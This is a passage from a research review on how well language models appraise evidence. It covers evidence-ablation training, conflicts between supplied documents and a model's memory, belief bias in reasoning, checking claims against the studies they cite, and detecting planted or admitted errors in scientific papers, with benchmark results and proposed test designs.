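REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning) is the training method that Deng and colleagues propose as a remedy. The model sees each training claim twice, once with the full text and once without the sentences that settle it. For a claim $c$, a text $S$, a correct label $l^*$ and the sentences $E^*$ that justify it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*,E^*\mid c,S)\;-\;\log P(\text{not enough information},\varnothing\mid c,S\setminus E^*)$$

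The first term rewards the model for giving the right label and citing the right sentences when it has the full text. The second rewards it for abstaining and citing nothing when those sentences are missing.

The second term would teach the model to abstain when it shouldn't if the shortened text still contained good evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but not every sentence that could. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models search for supporting sentences and added those that a majority picked. Without this step, the trained model was much worse at finding evidence. On Climate-FEVER, its combined score for precision and recall was 41.3 instead of 66.7.

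REAL raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER from 83.1% to 95.7% and its immediate sensitivity from 43.8% to 99.1%. The training used only FEVER, yet the model's immediate sensitivity on the other three datasets was between 92% and 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used only the full texts, gave similar accuracy on FEVER but an immediate sensitivity of 10.8%.

Part of this contrast may have little to do with memory. Deng and colleagues left out claims that the full text doesn't settle, so ordinary fine-tuning included no examples in which abstaining was correct. The model may simply have learned that the answer is always "supported" or "refuted". REAL training, by contrast, covered almost exactly what the test measures. The REAL-trained model's success on new datasets suggests that it learned something general about missing evidence. But on Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of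 isolated sentences from several sources, its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. It may have become too ready to abstain when the evidence is scattered.

REAL also teaches only one part of appraisal, because a model can learn to notice a missing sentence without learning to notice that a trial has no control group.

### Altering the evidence

When the text contradicts what a model remembers, the model has to choose between them. The results of such tests look inconsistent at first.

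Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found that models base their answers on the evidence they are given, almost regardless of whether the treatment is plausible. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence, the test built on Cochrane reviews, and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Without the trial reports, the nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, were more likely to call the effect of these treatments uncertain. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real medicines. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, swapping the treatment raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points.

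Mo and colleagues present this as a safety problem, which it is for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it is mostly reassuring for appraisal. Their questions begin "Given these studies", and the models answered from the studies even though nothing in their training suggests that bowling balls are an effective treatment. A careful human appraiser would also suspect a misprint or fraud, but the models' written reasoning seldom mentioned either possibility. The test also doesn't rule out answers from memory, because it changes the treatment's name but not the results, so a model that recognised the original trial could have recalled its result.

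In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) found much more resistance. They first asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, to see what each model believed and how consistently. They then supplied evidence that GPT-4o had rewritten to be misleading. On claims that the model had consistently judged correctly beforehand, DeepSeek-V3 kept its answer 72% of the time and Llama3-8B kept its answer 30% of the time.

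They count keeping the answer as a success, because they want models to give true verdicts. Their overall score is

$$\text{Margin} = CR + PR - 1$$

where the correction rate $CR$ is the share of initially wrong answers that accurate evidence puts right, and the persistence rate $PR$ is the share of initially right answers that survive misleading evidence. A model that always followed the text would have a correction rate of 1, a persistence rate of 0 and therefore a margin of 0. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.235. So on this measure a model whose verdicts always followed the evidence would rank below one that often overrode it, which makes the ranking a poor guide to appraisal.

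Their results for accurate evidence are more useful, because the true verdict is then also the one the text supports. When a model had been consistently wrong, accurate evidence corrected it only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. This is the clearest case in these studies of memory overriding a document.

The models' prior beliefs may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Few models have a settled answer about how a bowling ball affects blood pressure, but they often had one for the claims Sun and colleagues used, which fact-checkers had already investigated. The question probably matters too, since asking whether a claim is true encourages a model to use everything it learned in training.

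Larger models may also behave differently. Within the Llama 3 family, Sun and colleagues found that the margin rose from −0.66 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Because neither rate can exceed 1, a margin of 0.50 means that the larger model accepted at least half of the accurate corrections and resisted at least half of the misleading texts.

The choice of AI judge can change how large the conflict between document and memory appears. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models described data that was either true or deliberately false. One judge rated the descriptions of false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, while another found a gap three to four times as large.

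### When memory helps with the reading

Memory can influence a model's verdict even when the model doesn't recall the verdict itself. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure of each text and the reasoning each question required. A model that worked only from the text should do equally well on both versions.

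All nine models did worse on the invented texts when the question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.8 percentage points on these questions. Over the whole test, its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. Making GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer did not close the gap.

However, when the models got a reasoning question about an invented text wrong, they gave the answer from the real Wikipedia article only 1% to 3% of the time, so they were not just recalling the article. Familiar names seem to help a model keep track of a text. A model may therefore appraise a famous trial better than an obscure one, even if it bases both verdicts on the documents.

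A model can also draw on remembered evidence that isn't in the document. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a model that had to rank genes as causes of bowel cancer using only the data supplied. When the researchers labelled one gene "Gene_088", the model ranked it fifth and justified this from the data. When they used its real name, KRAS, the model ranked it first and cited the success of drugs that target it, which appeared nowhere in the data. The paper calls this "parametric knowledge". The fact is correct and may be useful to a doctor, but a reader who asked what the data showed would have received a verdict based partly on the model's memory.

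### Believable conclusions

Recalled knowledge also affects judgments of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that a syllogism's content influenced how both people and models judged its logic. On simpler inferences, both were accurate and content made little difference. If models rely on recalled knowledge when the logic is hard, that knowledge should affect their judgments of whole studies more than their judgments of syllogisms.

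Later syllogism experiments by Poddar and colleagues and by Bertolazzi and colleagues showed the same bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared ten models and found that the bias was larger in those whose internal representations of "valid" and "true" were more alike. Adjusting the activations to separate the two representations reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

A 2026 research competition tested for this bias by scoring systems on 960 syllogisms, both for accuracy and for how little believability affected their judgments. One entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), combined language models with a program that checks the logic formally. This works for syllogisms because their validity depends on their form, but there is no formal rule for deciding whether twelve friends are enough to support a claim about coffee.

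The bias also appears when new information should change a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this with rules that have exceptions and found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 showed a strong bias on one type of reasoning and a much weaker one on the other. Qwen3-32B showed almost none with extended thinking.

Reasoning at length may also make models too literal. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that when formal logic and ordinary understanding give different answers, models that reason at length favoured formal logic, while other models favoured ordinary understanding. Scientific papers routinely leave out premises that everyone in the field accepts, so a model that judges them very literally could reject sound arguments as incomplete.

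### Documents newer than the training data

Testing a model on new documents seems the simplest way to exclude memory, which is why the results of Zubeldia and colleagues on recent papers are so important. But it is hard to find out what a model has seen. According to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, although its developer gives December 2023 as the end of its training data. The model's own answers still indicated knowledge of events until early 2023. Some frontier models instead understated their knowledge. An examiner can't rely on a model's own account of what it remembers, and would be safest using documents published after the model's release, with web search switched off.

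Even then, the document's conclusion may not be new. Any model could predict the result of a coffee trial published last week, for example. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) measures this by having a model write, from memory, a fact-checking article about a new claim, then comparing the article with the evidence that human fact-checkers used. If the two largely match, the claim is recent but not novel. General knowledge of a field also helps. Zubeldia and colleagues' models caught more wrong citations in the field they seemed to have more knowledge of.

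Sun and colleagues also collected 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models got wrong without evidence. Given accurate evidence, Llama3-8B got only 3% wrong, while Gemini-2.5-Flash got 74% wrong. But all of these claims were true, so a model that accepted whatever it read would have got them all right. Llama3-8B had also followed misleading evidence most of the time, so its result may reflect credulity more than careful reading.

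Evidence can also contain the verdict. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) points out that in some datasets the evidence comes from the same fact-checking article that announces the ruling. A model can copy that ruling without assessing the evidence and still pass the tests for a grounded verdict, because its verdict will change whenever someone removes or alters the passage containing the ruling.

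### A test for current frontier models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. The most capable ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were tested only on reasoning and reading comprehension, not on appraising studies. A test of current frontier models would have to use whole study reports and vary the quality of the evidence separately from the believability of the conclusion.

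Researchers could start with sound trials on questions the models can already answer. They would change the names, dates and exact figures so that no model could recognise the original. They would then write four versions of each trial, combining a sound or damaged design with a believable or unbelievable result. They could damage the design by removing the control group throughout the report. The unbelievable results should be surprising but not absurd, because an absurd result is a good reason to doubt the trial itself. Experts in research methods would check each version. The researchers would then ask the model whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without mentioning whether the conclusion is true.

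Suppose a model answers "yes" this often:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound design** | 90% | 70% |
| **Damaged design** | 40% | 10% |

Two averages separate the influence of the evidence from that of belief:

$$\text{effect of evidence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(90-40)+(70-10)\big] = 55 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{effect of belief} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(90-70)+(40-10)\big] = 25 \text{ points}$$

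An ideal appraiser would score 100 for the effect of the design on its verdict and 0 for the effect of its prior beliefs. This model responds to the design, but its prior beliefs affect its verdict almost half as much as the design does. A model that scored low on both would have a different fault, such as approving nearly everything.

A fifth version could keep the design and the conclusion but leave out all the results. Experts would confirm that nothing in the remaining text supports the conclusion. Deng and colleagues could not guarantee this for their shortened texts. No model should approve this version. If a model approves it more often when the conclusion is believable, the extra approvals must come from what the model learned in training.

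## Checking a claim against the study it cites

People often hear about research from someone who cites a study to support a claim. To check the claim, a reader has to compare it with what the researchers did and found. Sometimes one sentence in the study is enough to tell whether it supports the claim. In other cases, the whole study seems consistent with the claim, and the reader has to notice that it could not have shown the claim to be true.

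### Short passages

Most tests of claim verification pair a claim with a short text, and recent systems score close to human level on them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, argue that these scores mostly reflect how well a system finds the right passage and matches it to the claim. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out its reasoning for about 30,000 examples from nine widely used datasets, then sorted the reasoning into six kinds. Most often the model found a passage that stated or contradicted the claim. It seldom had to combine several sentences, except in one dataset of news summaries, where it did so about half the time.

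Matching can fail on very easy claims. One specialised verifier rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the text gave the boiling point as 212F.

The datasets may require more reasoning than this analysis suggests, because Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the reference label, which probably included many of the hardest. They also trained a very small model on the remaining examples and studied its mistakes. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from excessive caution, such as rejecting a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the text didn't mention the number of genomes.

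Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues had annotators mark whether each of the 1,500 claims in RECV, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence, calls for deduction or abduction (inference to the best explanation). In one deductive case, a post mentioned 148 passengers and crew on an airliner that crashed in the French Alps, but the news report used as evidence refutes this because it gives the number as 150. One abductive claim is that recent climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal. The evidence discusses only Neptune's long seasons, but the annotators counted the claim as supported because Pluto is near Neptune and probably similar.

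The error rates below are averages over three models (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and several prompts.

| Source of the claims | Errors on deductive claims | Errors on abductive claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10.3% of 471 | 32.0% of 29 |
| Online claims about climate | 15.6% of 398 | 48.6% of 102 |
| Social media rumours, with news reports as evidence | 20.1% of 464 | 44.7% of 36 |

Only the climate claims include enough abductive cases to say much about, and most of the errors there were failures to accept supported claims. The evidence supports 88 of the 102 claims and refutes 14. The models made about 50 errors on average, so even if they got all 14 refuted claims wrong, they failed to accept about 35 of the supported ones. Answering "supported" every time would have produced only 14 errors.

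Some of that caution was reasonable, since the models could answer only "supports" or "refutes", and a careful reader might well decline to infer Pluto's climate from Neptune's. Having to explain their reasoning before answering made the models even less likely to answer "supports", and GPT-4's error rate on the abductive climate claims rose from 20.6% to 47.1%.

A few reference labels also look wrong. All the models accepted the claim that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, given evidence that it is a Chinese university in Beijing. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues present this as an error, but the models seem to have been right.

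### Evidence spread across a paper

In a full paper, the evidence for a claim may be many pages away from it. Javaji and colleagues tested whether models can connect the two. Their benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, consists of 100 AI papers from 2024 in which annotators marked the claims and the passages that support them. They tested six models in three ways: with one prompt for everything, with separate prompts for claims, evidence and conclusions, and with a new prompt for each claim.

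In each model's best results, precision on claims ranged from 39% to 66% and recall from 56% to 72%. Evidence was harder to pick out, with recall of 49% to 69% but precision of only 25% to 42%.

Prompting for one claim at a time helped models find more evidence and worked better on long papers, but it also produced many more links than the annotators had marked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned 639 pairs of claims and evidence, and a Llama model returned 659, each about twice the annotators' total. In Claude's pairs, the claim and its evidence were 119 sentences apart on average. Some of these distant links may be real connections that the annotators missed, since the annotators had low agreement about evidence.

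Javaji and colleagues also asked the models whether each conclusion was justified, but did not score the answers. CLAIM-BENCH therefore measures how well models find evidence, but not how well they judge whether it supports a conclusion.

### False claims with real citations

Health misinformation provides a good test of that judgment, because people often cite genuine studies for claims the studies don't support. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, collected such claims from Health Feedback, an organisation that works with scientists to review health claims. They rebuilt each claim as an argument with a gap in it. One of their examples is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19:

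| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Accurate premise | Chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. |
| Context from the study | The researchers used cell cultures. |
| False premise that fills the gap | The results apply to people, because the human body consists of cells. |
| Type of fallacy | Composition: assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. |

The study dates from 2005, before COVID-19. Researchers infected cells with the earlier SARS virus and added chloroquine, which halved infection at low concentrations and cut it by up to 94% at high ones. The claim therefore depends on two more false premises, that hydroxychloroquine works just as chloroquine does and that the two viruses respond alike. Someone who only matches the claim to the most similar passage will find a drug with almost the same name inhibiting a coronavirus, and may well approve the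 claim.

A follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), replaced the earlier summaries with passages from the studies themselves. The resulting dataset, MissciPlus, includes 84 claims set aside for testing. Small classifiers that the researchers trained to check scientific claims were right 82% to 91% of the time on ordinary test data, but labelled 37% to 56% of these false claims as supported. The classifiers treated passages that exposed the gap in an argument, such as a description of the cell cultures, much as they treated irrelevant passages.

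Sometimes no passage in the cited study shows that it fails to support the claim. Glockner and colleagues could not link about a quarter of their summary points to any single passage, and 42% of those points concerned things missing from the study, such as a comparison group that wore no masks.

### Verdicts on 84 false claims

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave the same 84 claims to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B. The models could choose from three verdicts:

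- "Correct" means that the claim represents the study faithfully.
- "Incorrect" means that it misrepresents or contradicts the study.
- "Not enough information" means that the study doesn't provide adequate evidence to support or refute the claim.

The expected answer was always "incorrect". Each model read either the full study or just the relevant passages, and received either a short prompt or a detailed one. With the detailed prompt, the model had to summarise the study's methods and findings, state exactly what the claim asserts, and find the parts of the study that support the claim, contradict it, or have been "distorted or exaggerated by the claim". It then chose a verdict and justified it. Ghafoor and colleagues ran each setting three times and averaged the results. They also asked the models about the claims without providing any study.

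| Model | Study and prompt | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | "Not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No study | 7.5% | 84.9% | 7.5% |
| | Full study, short prompt | 20.6% | 32.5% | 46.8% |
| | Full study, detailed prompt | 15.9% | 74.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No study | 12.7% | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| | Full study, short prompt | 32.1% | 19.8% | 45.6% |
| | Full study, detailed prompt | 38.6% | 44.6% | 15.7% |
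| Qwen3-32B | No study | 4.8% | 82.1% | 8.3% |
| | Full study, short prompt | 30.6% | 39.7% | 29.8% |
| | Full study, detailed prompt | 23.8% | 73.4% | 2.8% |

Some rows add up to less than 100% because the models occasionally gave no usable verdict.

With the detailed prompt, GPT-5 gave the expected verdict 74.6% of the time when it read full studies, up from 32.5%. But nearly nine tenths of that gain came from claims it had previously labeled "not enough information". The share of false claims it approved as "correct" fell only from 20.6% to 15.9%. When GPT-5 read selected passages instead, the detailed prompt raised the rate of expected verdicts from 42.5% to 69.1%, but the share of false claims the model approved stayed at about 19%.

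Changing a verdict from "not enough information" to "incorrect" may not reflect better judgment, because both can fit the same claim. The detailed prompt defines "not enough information" as too little evidence to support or refute a claim. A study of chloroquine in cell cultures meets that definition if the claim is about curing patients with a different drug. The claim also misrepresents the study, so "incorrect" fits too. Both verdicts mean that the study doesn't support the claim, so Glockner and colleagues counted any verdict other than "supported" as a successful rejection when they tested their classifiers. By that rule, GPT-5 rejected 79% of the claims with the short prompt and 84% with the detailed one. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse with the detailed prompt, approving a larger share of false claims.

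Claude Opus 4.7 was also the most consistent model. On full studies with the detailed prompt, it gave the same verdict in all three runs for every claim, yet only 44.6% of its verdicts were "incorrect". Ghafoor and colleagues call this its best result, although their results table lists 48.0%, with slightly lower consistency, for selected passages. Repeating the question, a common way to check an answer, would only have made the model's mistakes look more trustworthy. The problem does not seem to affect all Claude models, since the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 76.2% on full studies in a single run.

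GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B all called more of the claims incorrect when they had no study to read. Claude approved 12.7% of the claims without a study and between 27% and 49% with one, depending on the setting. The studies often made a false claim look better supported than it was. Without a study, the models could probably recall that the claims were false, because many are well-known pandemic misinformation and Health Feedback's reviews are public.

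Part of the drop may occur because adding a study changes the question from whether the claim is true to whether the study supports it. A model can then reasonably answer "not enough information" about a claim it would correctly label false without the study. This doesn't explain the extra "correct" verdicts. Removing parts of a study (evidence ablation) could help show which ones led to those errors.

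### Whether the reasons match the experts'

A model can reach the expected verdict for a bad reason, so Ghafoor and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with those of Health Feedback's reviewers. They used GPT-5 to turn each explanation into a "reasoning graph", a chain that leads from the claim to a named fallacy. Their illustration is a claim about hydroxychloroquine, probably the one above. With details from the 2005 study filled in, the chain would run roughly like this:

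1. **Claim:** hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19.
2. **Study context:** the researchers treated infected cells in a laboratory with chloroquine.
3. **Study finding:** the drug greatly reduced infection in those cells.
4. **Premise that exposes the fault:** an effect in a few cell cultures is too little to show that patients recover.
5. **Fallacy:** hasty generalisation.

The human explanation produced one chain, which ended in hasty generalisation. The model's explanation produced a matching chain and a second one that ended in the fallacy of exclusion, which means ignoring evidence that counts against a claim. The second chain matched nothing in the human explanation, but it could still be a good reason to reject the claim.

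Ghafoor and colleagues therefore checked every unmatched chain in two steps. First, GPT-5 wrote questions about each part of the chain and answered them once from the chain and once from the study, and one of the researchers compared the answers. If the study supported the chain, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B then scored whether the chain was relevant to the claim and sufficient to justify the verdict. The results cover only chains from explanations that reached the expected verdict when the full study and the detailed prompt were used.

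| Model | Chains | Matched the experts | Valid by another route | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 62.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 75.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 70.1% | 19.7% |

GPT-5's reasoning matched the experts' on 32.1% of the 84 claims, Qwen's on 15.5% and Claude's on 8.3%. These shares include claims on which a model gave the wrong verdict and so had no reasoning to compare, which lowers Claude's figure most. When only the reasoning chains are counted, Claude had the highest share of acceptable ones. Claude seems to have rejected too few claims, but its reasons for the ones it did reject were usually good.

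The low match rates don't show that the models reason badly, because a match required the same fallacy label and people often disagree about those labels. In the original Missci data, chance-corrected agreement between Glockner and colleagues' annotators was only 0.52. Glockner and colleagues labelled the gaps in the hydroxychloroquine argument as composition and false equivalence, whereas the human explanation in Ghafoor and colleagues' example received only hasty generalisation. All three labels are defensible. The matching was lenient in other respects, because two passages could count as similar even if they took different positions on the same point.

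The high rates of valid reasoning are also uncertain. GPT-5 built the graphs, wrote the questions and was one of the three judges, and its own explanations were among those tested. The other two judges could outvote it on the scores but could not correct a badly built graph. If GPT-5 is better at extracting arguments from text written in its own style, its explanations would yield more chains and so more chances to match an expert. Ghafoor and colleagues compared its graphs with a human annotator's and found good agreement, but only for GPT-5's own explanations.

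The human check also affected the results substantially. When the comparison of answers suggested that a chain had no basis in the study, the same researcher rechecked it, knowing which model had written it. For Qwen, this raised the share of chains that were unmatched but grounded in the study from 49.6% to 81.1%. The researcher may have been right, since Ghafoor and colleagues say many of the automatic questions were too vague. Even so, a second person who didn't know which model wrote each chain should have repeated the check.

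The judges of relevance and sufficiency also had an easy task. They were told to assume that every part of the chain was valid, and they knew the intended verdict was "incorrect". They rated almost every chain as fully relevant. A harder task would have been to read the study and the explanation without knowing the verdict and say what followed from them.

### Adding claims that the studies support

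The biggest weakness of the test is that all 84 claims are false, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 100%. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a set of supported claims. Until someone adds them, the jump from 32.5% to 74.6% could mean that the detailed prompt made GPT-5 better at checking claims, or only that it made GPT-5 more likely to call any claim incorrect. Asking a model to find what a claim has distorted suggests that the claim is distorted.

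Earlier results suggest a real risk that models will find fault with true claims. Glockner and colleagues combined their 84 false claims with 100 true health claims from other datasets and asked three older models to identify any fallacy in the reasoning or report that there was none. GPT-3.5 reported a fallacy in 85% of the false claims and 92% of the true ones. Llama 2 reported one in about 99% of each, so testing either model on the false claims alone would have greatly overstated its ability to detect bad reasoning.

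They also asked each model to judge both sets of claims, with and without passages from the studies. The table shows the share of claims each model called true.

| Model | False claims, no passages | False claims, with passages | True claims, no passages | True claims, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
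| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% |

The passages led every model to approve more of both the true and the false claims. GPT-4's approvals rose by 24 points on the false claims but by only 5 on the true ones, so the passages made it worse at telling them apart. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also got worse at this, and only Llama 2 improved.

This is the closest thing so far to a balanced test, but the true and false claims came from different sources, and each true claim had one passage while most false ones had several. The true claims were also the ones their passages supported, so a model could score well by recalling which claims were true.

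A better test would use several claims about the same study. For the 2005 study, these might include the supported claim that chloroquine sharply reduced infection with the earlier SARS virus in cell cultures and the unsupported claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The examiner would keep the claims similar in length and confidence so that a model couldn't identify the unsupported ones by their tone. Some unsupported claims should also be true. For example, large trials have since shown that hydroxychloroquine doesn't cure COVID-19, but the 2005 study isn't evidence of that. Supported claims that are false could come from sound studies whose results later research overturned.

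The examiner would ask only whether the study supports the claim, so that "incorrect" and "not enough information" no longer compete for the same cases. The score would give equal weight to both kinds of mistake:

$$\text{balanced score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{supported claims accepted} + \text{unsupported claims rejected}\big)$$

A model that rejects every claim would score 50%. So would a model that judges claims only by whether they match facts learned in training, if half of the claims in each group are true.

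A model that rejects more unsupported claims can still be a worse appraiser if it also rejects more supported ones. The detailed prompt more than doubled how often GPT-5 gave the expected verdict. Counting both "incorrect" and "not enough information" as rejections, it raised GPT-5's rejection of unsupported claims from 79.4% to 84.1%. Suppose that GPT-5 would accept 90% of supported claims with the short prompt, for a balanced score of 84.7%. If it still accepted 90% with the detailed prompt, the score would rise to 87.1%, but if it accepted only 80%, the score would fall to 82.1%.

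## Finding errors in whole papers

A reviewer who reads a whole paper doesn't know whether it contains an error, while someone who checks a claim against a study knows what to look for. To measure how many errors a model catches, researchers need papers with known errors. They either plant errors in sound papers or collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake.

### Planted and admitted errors

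Researchers who plant an error know what and where it is, and they can plant hundreds in papers too new for a model to have seen. But real authors may not make the same mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, spread evenly over many categories. Real errors may be distributed differently, and Litvak warns that the kinds models miss could be the most common or the most important.

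Whoever plants the errors also decides how hard the test is. Models found Litvak's first set of errors too easily, and the test became difficult only when Litvak deleted text as well as altering it. Edits can also leave traces. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people read 50 contradictions that a model had written into papers. The readers thought 34% fitted badly with the sentences around them and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A model might therefore find an error by noticing awkward wording, without understanding the science.

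A test built from admitted errors contains real errors, but only those that someone noticed and the authors conceded. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. They kept an error only if the complaint pointed to a specific place, a reader could see it in the paper itself, and the paper's authors had acknowledged it. Of the 91 errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated images, 18 are values that don't match, and only two concern the set-up of an experiment. Authors probably rarely withdraw a paper because its conclusion was too broad.

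A list of admitted errors may also be incomplete. If a model flags a mistake that nobody has reported, SPOT counts it as a false alarm, although Son and colleagues think this is rare. Papers with planted errors can contain other mistakes too, so someone has to check each flag to count false alarms fairly.

### Thirty papers newer than the models

Zubeldia and colleagues did check the flags, which makes their test the most informative of these. They took 15 astrophysics preprints submitted on 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints submitted on 15 July 2026, none longer than 20 pages. They made four copies of each paper, left one unaltered and put one error of each of four types in each of the others. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear error and once as a blatant error. This produced 357 errors instead of 360 because one paper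 had too few equations for the three mathematical errors.

| Type of error | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A figure quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5%. | A limit that the cited work calls an upper bound becomes a lower bound. |
| Number | A ratio of 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies and the body 14. |
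| Mathematics | A minor term in an equation changes sign. | An equation adds a mass to quantities that have no units. |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect". | The abstract contradicts the results. |

They gave each copy to three models, using prompts of three lengths. The shortest was only a request for a referee report. The 471-word prompt listed the four types of error to look for, and the longest, at almost 6,000 words, gave detailed instructions for finding them. They also tested Skepthical, their own reviewing system, which divides the work among several models, runs code to check numbers and equations, and downloads cited papers to check them against the manuscript's descriptions.

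Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged by majority vote whether a review had identified each planted error. One of the researchers repeated 132 of these judgments for a single astrophysics paper, without seeing the models' results, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

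| Reviewer | Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One line | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| | 471 words | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One line | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| | 471 words | 52.5% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
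| | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One line | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| | 471 words | 20.9% | 48.9% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

With the one-line prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better instructions narrowed the gap, mostly by helping the weaker models. Gemini's detection rate rose from 12% to 37% in astrophysics and from 11% to 51% in machine learning. When a model is simply asked for a review, a poor result can therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the model.

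Longer instructions did not always help models find more errors. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found more errors with the 471-word prompt than with the detailed one, but 17% of its flags on unaltered papers were false with the shorter prompt, compared with 3% with the detailed one.

Detection rates also varied by type of error. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers, 76% of the mathematical ones and 73% of the general ones, but only 18% of the citation errors. In machine learning papers, the rates were 91%, 91%, 84% and 58%, in the same order.

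Models generally found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but among the general errors, they found those of middle severity less often than the subtle ones. The middle level included methods that contradicted the results and mentions of evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. These are closer to failures of support than the subtle errors, which were mostly typing errors and inconsistent notation. Excluding two very weak systems, the average detection rate for the middle level was 41% in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning, compared with 54% and 71% for the subtle level.

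The ability to run code helped only when the prompt led the model to use it. Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run software and search for papers, found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers with the detailed prompt, while the same Claude model without tools found 79%. With the one-line prompt, Claude Code wrote no checking scripts and found fewer errors overall than Claude did without tools.

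### Why fetching cited papers helped in only one field

Skepthical downloads cited papers, which made a large difference in astrophysics, where it found 47% of the citation errors and no other system found more than 29%. In machine learning, it found 53%, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found with the detailed prompt and no access to the cited papers.

Part of the reason is that the machine-learning errors were easier for anyone who knew the field to spot. Such a reader may notice, without looking anything up, that an author has credited a famous method to the wrong paper. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the 45 citation errors in each field, and it put 14 of the machine-learning errors in this category but only 4 of the astrophysics ones.

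The mix of errors explains only about a quarter of the difference between the two fields. Together, the three models with detailed prompts found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. If the machine-learning errors had been the same mix as the astrophysics ones, the models would still have found 39.6%. The models seem to recall the machine-learning literature better, so they could find errors there without fetching the source.

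Claude Code could also have downloaded papers, but it never did. Skepthical's designers made retrieval compulsory, but the tool still missed about half of the citation errors, mainly because it checks only a limited number of claims per paper and often didn't select the faulty one.

### How the false alarms were counted

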